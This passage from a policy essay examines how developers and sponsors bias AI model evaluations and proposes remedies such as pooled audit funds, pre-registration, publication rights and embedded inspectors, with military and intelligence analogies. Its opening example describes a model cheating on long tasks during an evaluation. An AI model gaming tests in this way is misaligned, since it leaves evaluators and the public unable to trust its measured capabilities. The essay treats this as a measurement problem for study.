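For example, suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator excludes the attempts that involved cheating, and 70 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as success. Tasks of that length are then beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or within it, respectively.

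METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores, provided by OpenAI, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. An outside assessor whose own test fails may have to rely on the sponsor's information, as the minister's assessor had to learn the plan from the general.

The figure a developer prefers also depends on the decision it will inform. A company selling a model to software firms would prefer 270 hours, but the same company would prefer 11.3 hours if it had to show that the model is below a danger threshold. To allow for commission bias, a reader has to know what the figure was for, because the same sponsor may inflate it in an advertisement and understate it in a safety report.

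Developers can also submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that a few large companies could test several versions privately and choose which score to publish, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings differed only by luck, the best would still score about two standard deviations above the average.

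Choosing the best version isn't misleading if it really is better and the company releases it. But the Llama 4 version that Meta promoted on the site was tuned for conversation and was not the one it released. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from users' votes, while 83 models with public weights received about 30 per cent between them. A company can use such data to train its next model to win votes. The site's operators disputed some of the study's figures and defended private testing as a way to learn which version people prefer.

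The operators had already tightened their rules in April 2025, after the Llama 4 episode. They also formed a company that year, and by September it was selling evaluations to model developers. The company therefore now ranks models from some of its own customers, much as S&P did with bonds after it began to charge the companies that issued them.

### Who may audit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September 2026, made independent evaluation one of four safety measures. It is voluntary and one page long, and according to Reuters it doesn't explain how the reviews should work. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its November agreements, although it had itself written the terms of access with the assessors.

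More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter in which evaluators set out stricter conditions. They want assessors to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies, and be safe from retaliation. Under OpenAI's own principles from the same month, which overlap with the letter on control of findings, assessors should also disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. But a company can break its own principles without legal consequences.

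Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, to which people could report misconduct. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits.

Registration can keep out frauds and incompetents, but it doesn't change who hires the auditor. Gujarat also had rules about who could audit a factory, yet its auditors still passed most of the plants that broke the limit for soot and dust. Certification with legal protection creates a stronger temptation. If developers could choose among several certifying bodies, each body would have a reason to be slightly more lenient than the others, and a developer refused by a strict body could apply to another.

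## Arrangements that reduce the bias and what they cost

The Gujarat reform, which took the choice and payment of auditors away from the factories and added repeat measurements, removed most of the bias there. Nobody has yet tried all of these changes together on an AI company or an army, but people have proposed or tried most of them individually.

### Somebody else hires and pays

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Each would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, choose one for each company and pay them. Assessors would rotate after a set period and could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

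The fund would stop a company from picking the most optimistic team, and would remove most of its power to reward a team for being agreeable. If the fund assigns the work and ignores the client's opinion, assessors no longer lose future contracts by writing unfavourable reports.

Money doesn't look like the main obstacle. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate with "very high uncertainty" that a basic audit, which takes much of what the company says on trust, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. One based mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves over several months might cost $1 million or more. Even a $10 million contribution would buy several of those. (Some of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in demand for audits.)

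But the fund would not control access. If the company still decides what the assigned team can see, the team has a reason to soften its criticism to keep the company's cooperation. The fund's own board could also lean towards the industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Even competing companies may all prefer lenient assessors, so they shouldn't be able to appoint the people who choose the assessors.

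Evaluators can also rely on donations instead of client fees, as METR does. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many evaluators belong to a small network of charities and AI companies that share staff and donors. A donor with shares in an AI company probably cares less about a single report than the company does, but still has a stake in the result. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it assesses to pay a market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and any other grants or investments from those companies. Under this arrangement, an evaluator may still hope to be hired again, but readers know who paid for the assessment.

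### Other business and the next job

An assessor paid a fixed fee may still want other business from the client. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep audits strictly separate from consulting and limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client.

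Other professions often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent. Few auditors could find that many, so Brundage and colleagues think the limit may have to be higher unless the firm also has clients outside frontier AI.

Cooling-off periods address a different incentive, the prospect of a future job. An auditor has to wait before joining a company he has assessed, and a former employee has to wait before auditing his old company. These rules shrink the pool of qualified auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a company that trains them. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor with no direct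 stake in the company.

The main standard so far is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. It bars the assessed company from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances and requires the evaluator to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) points out that AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Somebody who resigned last month, or has a job offer from the company, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as an example. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

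A longer list of questions would take little effort to add. Excluding everyone with past ties would make it much harder to find staff. American heart specialists use a compromise on their guideline panels. A member with ties to a drug company can join the discussion, so the panel still benefits from what they know, but they can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

### Terms fixed in advance

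A general who sees the results first can choose whichever of three measures suits him, which helps him in much the same way as choosing among three studies. Researchers prevent this through *pre-registration*, recording their questions, measures and criteria for success before they have any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI audits.

Medicine offers some evidence that registering the main outcome in advance matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials funded by an American government institute, mostly of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Part of the fall may have occurred because doctors had already found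 the easier improvements. But the size of the drop suggests that even publicly funded researchers had been choosing measures that made the treatments look better.

Pre-registration does not correct a question slanted from the start. Chamberlain wrote his list of allies before the Chiefs of Staff began work, so registering the list would only have preserved its omission. The minister or the assessor therefore has to write the terms of reference, or at least be able to change them.

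Too rigid a plan can also stop an assessor from following up unexpected findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry, because a company can formally comply with a narrow one while leaving serious risks unexamined. Assessors can have this freedom and still be held to the plan if they date and explain each question they add and still answer the original ones. The exact test items should stay secret, or the company could train its model on them.

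For published comparisons of AI models, the forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a model to an outside auditor at least a week before release. The auditor would commit beforehand to publishing the results at launch. If the company wanted to use its own harness, the auditor would report the score from that harness beside one from a standard setup. The company could no longer withhold a disappointing result, but someone would still have to check that the released model was the one submitted.

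### The right to publish, and to say what is missing

A sponsor that no longer chooses the evaluator, sets the pay or frames the question can still withhold the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that Geoffrey Hinton signed, proposes narrower restrictions. It would let companies redact a report only to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only through a process with a time limit. It would also allow evaluators to speak directly to the company's board.

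Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report list what it left out and why, including any refusal of access. If the company refused without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors are allowed to. Readers would then know that something was missing, as Milgrom's buyer did. Apollo's reports on OpenAI will also name the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

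Most evaluation reports have disclosed much less. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems, by developers and outsiders, from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered various subjects. The average was 1.30 for the limitations of the work, but 0.35 for the assessors' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Seventeen of the reports gave no information about selection and payment, and the other three gave very little. The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the tests, so a sound evaluation could score badly, but its readers couldn't tell that it was sound.

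The record should also include the sponsor's comments on the draft. If every correction the sponsor requested raised the estimate, readers would have reason to look for errors that had made it too high.

Publishing an assessment can do harm that no contract prevents. A list of a model's weaknesses can help an attacker, and a company that fears embarrassment may stop inviting assessors. A study of a planned offensive cannot be published, but the staff college could have the right to send its report, uncut, to a parliamentary committee that meets in secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for companies, in which the board would get the full report and the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An honest analyst could not have signed such a statement for the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate, which did not fairly summarize the full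 one.

### Opposed advocates

The minister could hire one assessor for each side instead of looking for a neutral one. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this can produce more evidence. Suppose she will order a limited attack unless she learns of good reasons for a full offensive or for no attack, and that she can pay an assessor only according to her decision. She will order the limited attack if a single assessor works hard and finds strong reasons on both sides, but also if he does nothing, so she can't reward the hard work without also rewarding idleness. If she pays him only for changing her mind, he will stop as soon as he has a good argument for one side, because he would lose his bonus if he also found one for the other.

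Using two assessors removes the problem. The decision-maker pays one if she moves towards the full offensive and the other if she moves away from it, so each has a reason to keep investigating whatever his rival finds.

Each side also has a reason to hide information that hurts its case, so the scheme depends on the other side being able to find it. Suppose a disinterested team would put the offensive's chance of success at 48 per cent. If the general's team reports 58 and an equally well-informed team of opponents reports 38, the average matches the disinterested estimate. If the opponents can't see the plan and argue the figure down only to 44, the average is 51. Team B in 1976 was more lopsided, since it had no opposing panel.

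A cheaper arrangement is to have someone in the room play devil's advocate. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) tested this in a laboratory with groups recommending a business strategy. Some groups sought consensus. In others, half the group attacked the recommendation or argued for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Both kinds of conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, and arguing for a rival plan was better than criticism alone at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. Losing that goodwill would be a problem for an army, because officers who argued against a plan may have to lead the attack.

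Assigning someone to play devil's advocate seems to work less well than including someone who really disagrees. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that contained a genuine dissenter with groups in which somebody played the role. Genuine dissent prompted more and better solutions than any of three versions of the role, including one in which the others knew that the devil's advocate believed what he was arguing. Perhaps people find it easy to discount a speech that somebody has been told to make.

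Together, the two experiments show that assigned criticism is better than none and that real disagreement is better still. Neither experiment put anyone's career at risk, and that risk is the usual reason real dissenters keep quiet. The minister needs an officer who thinks the offensive is a mistake, and to make sure the general can't post him to a remote garrison for saying so.

### Keeping score

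An assessor who depends on a reputation for accuracy has less to gain from pleasing one client. To build that reputation, he has to give probabilities that somebody later compares with events. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts with what happened. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events they called likely happened even more often than their probabilities implied. They were more underconfident in the forecasts that mattered most for policy, possibly because an error there would have hurt them more.

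Barnes had managed the unit, so he had an interest in the result. The study shows that an intelligence agency can track its analysts' accuracy with few resources. It had no comparison group of analysts who gave no numbers, so it can't show that the tracking made them accurate.

The usual way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. An assessor who believes an attack has a 45 per cent chance of success can expect an average score of about 0.25 if he reports that figure, and 0.27 if he reports 60 per cent to please the general. An honest forecast always has the best expected score, but the difference here is small enough that a firm hoping for years of army work might accept it. A bonus for accuracy, like the one Gujarat paid its auditors, makes the difference worth more.

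It also takes a long time to distinguish the bias from luck. If an assessor rates roughly even chances 10 percentage points too high, it takes about 100 assessments for the gap to reach twice the typical error from chance, and no general plans that many offensives. If the minister refuses an attack, nobody finds out whether it would have worked, so an assessor who condemned every plan might never be proved wrong. The minister could instead score the assessor's forecasts of things that happen either way, such as how many enemy battalions reach the river by Friday. An AI company could similarly score forecasts of how its next checkpoint will perform, which it can check within weeks.

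### A duty to reply

The minister can still ignore a sound report. American law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to respond in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The secretary must say whether the department will carry out all, part or none of the recommendation, and give reasons for any refusal. In Britain, a department's most senior official can demand a written order from the minister before spending money on a project that the official considers poor value or unworkable.

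Neither rule changes who makes the decision. Both require more than the American law on weapons programmes, under which an official has to consider CAPE's estimate but doesn't have to explain why he prefers the air force's. A minister could reply in one page, listing the findings she rejects and what she believes instead. Her reply would also expose misunderstandings. If Kennedy had written in February 1961 that he took "a fair chance" to mean better than even, General Gray could have told him that the Chiefs meant three in ten.

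The evidence that such replies change decisions is weak, since departments might have adopted the sensible recommendations anyway. Officials can also learn to write empty replies. A minister who dislikes explaining herself may not order a study at all, so the duty to reply works best at approval stages where a study is mandatory.

### The case for staying close

Several of these arrangements keep the assessor away from the people who decide. The strongest objection to them is that an isolated assessor is often useless. He may spend three weeks studying a river crossing that the minister ruled out after the first week. He doesn't know which options she would consider, what the army has already tried, or which officer privately thinks the bridges will fail.

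Sherman Kent argued in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) that analysts had to be close enough to policymakers to get guidance from them, but not so close that they lost their objectivity. He considered too much distance the greater danger, though people often remember him as an advocate of detachment.

Even so, Willmoore Kendall complained in a review that year that Kent kept analysts too far from politics. Kendall thought analysts should help leaders shape events, rather than predict foreigners' behaviour as if American policy had no effect on it. His argument is hard to dismiss when the decision is about an offensive, since nobody can judge its prospects without knowing the plan. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis for much of the 1980s, also pushed his staff to be more useful to policymakers. At his confirmation hearings in 1991, former colleagues accused him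 of slanting reports on the Soviet Union to suit the Reagan administration, which he denied.

Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) suggests that distance matters less than either side assumed. He argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and need help winning over its opponents. In 1964 Kent's own office wrote a paper doubting that the loss of South Vietnam would quickly bring down its neighbours. President Johnson, who didn't yet need to persuade a hostile public, ignored the paper and left the analysts alone. By 1967 support for the war was falling, and his administration pressed the CIA to accept the military's lower count of enemy forces, which it did. Closeness may also have played a part, since the CIA's director, Richard Helms, was by then a regular guest at Johnson's Tuesday lunches.

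Rovner worked from a handful of famous cases, which can't show how often closeness does harm. If he is right, though, the minister should get her assessment before she announces anything. His argument also counts against publishing every study immediately, because there is more reason to distort a report that the public will read. A right to publish is safer if the assessor holds it and the minister can't choose which parts are published.

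Rotation, long cooling-off periods and a ban on working at two AI companies all leave the assessor knowing less, but the other arrangements need not. A fund can pay a team that works inside the company and sees every record, while the company has no control over the terms of the assessment, the text of the report or the team members' careers.

American nuclear power stations have worked in roughly this way for decades, and Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators draws on them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at each operating plant. The plant must give them the same access as its regular employees, but the commission hires them, pays them and reassigns them after at most seven years. Even so, the inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not notice that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid before workers found the damage in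 2002.

To assess the offensive, the minister could place the staff college team in the general's headquarters for a month, with access to his maps, his war games and the quartermaster. The general should have no say in who is on the team, which questions it answers or who gets promoted afterwards.
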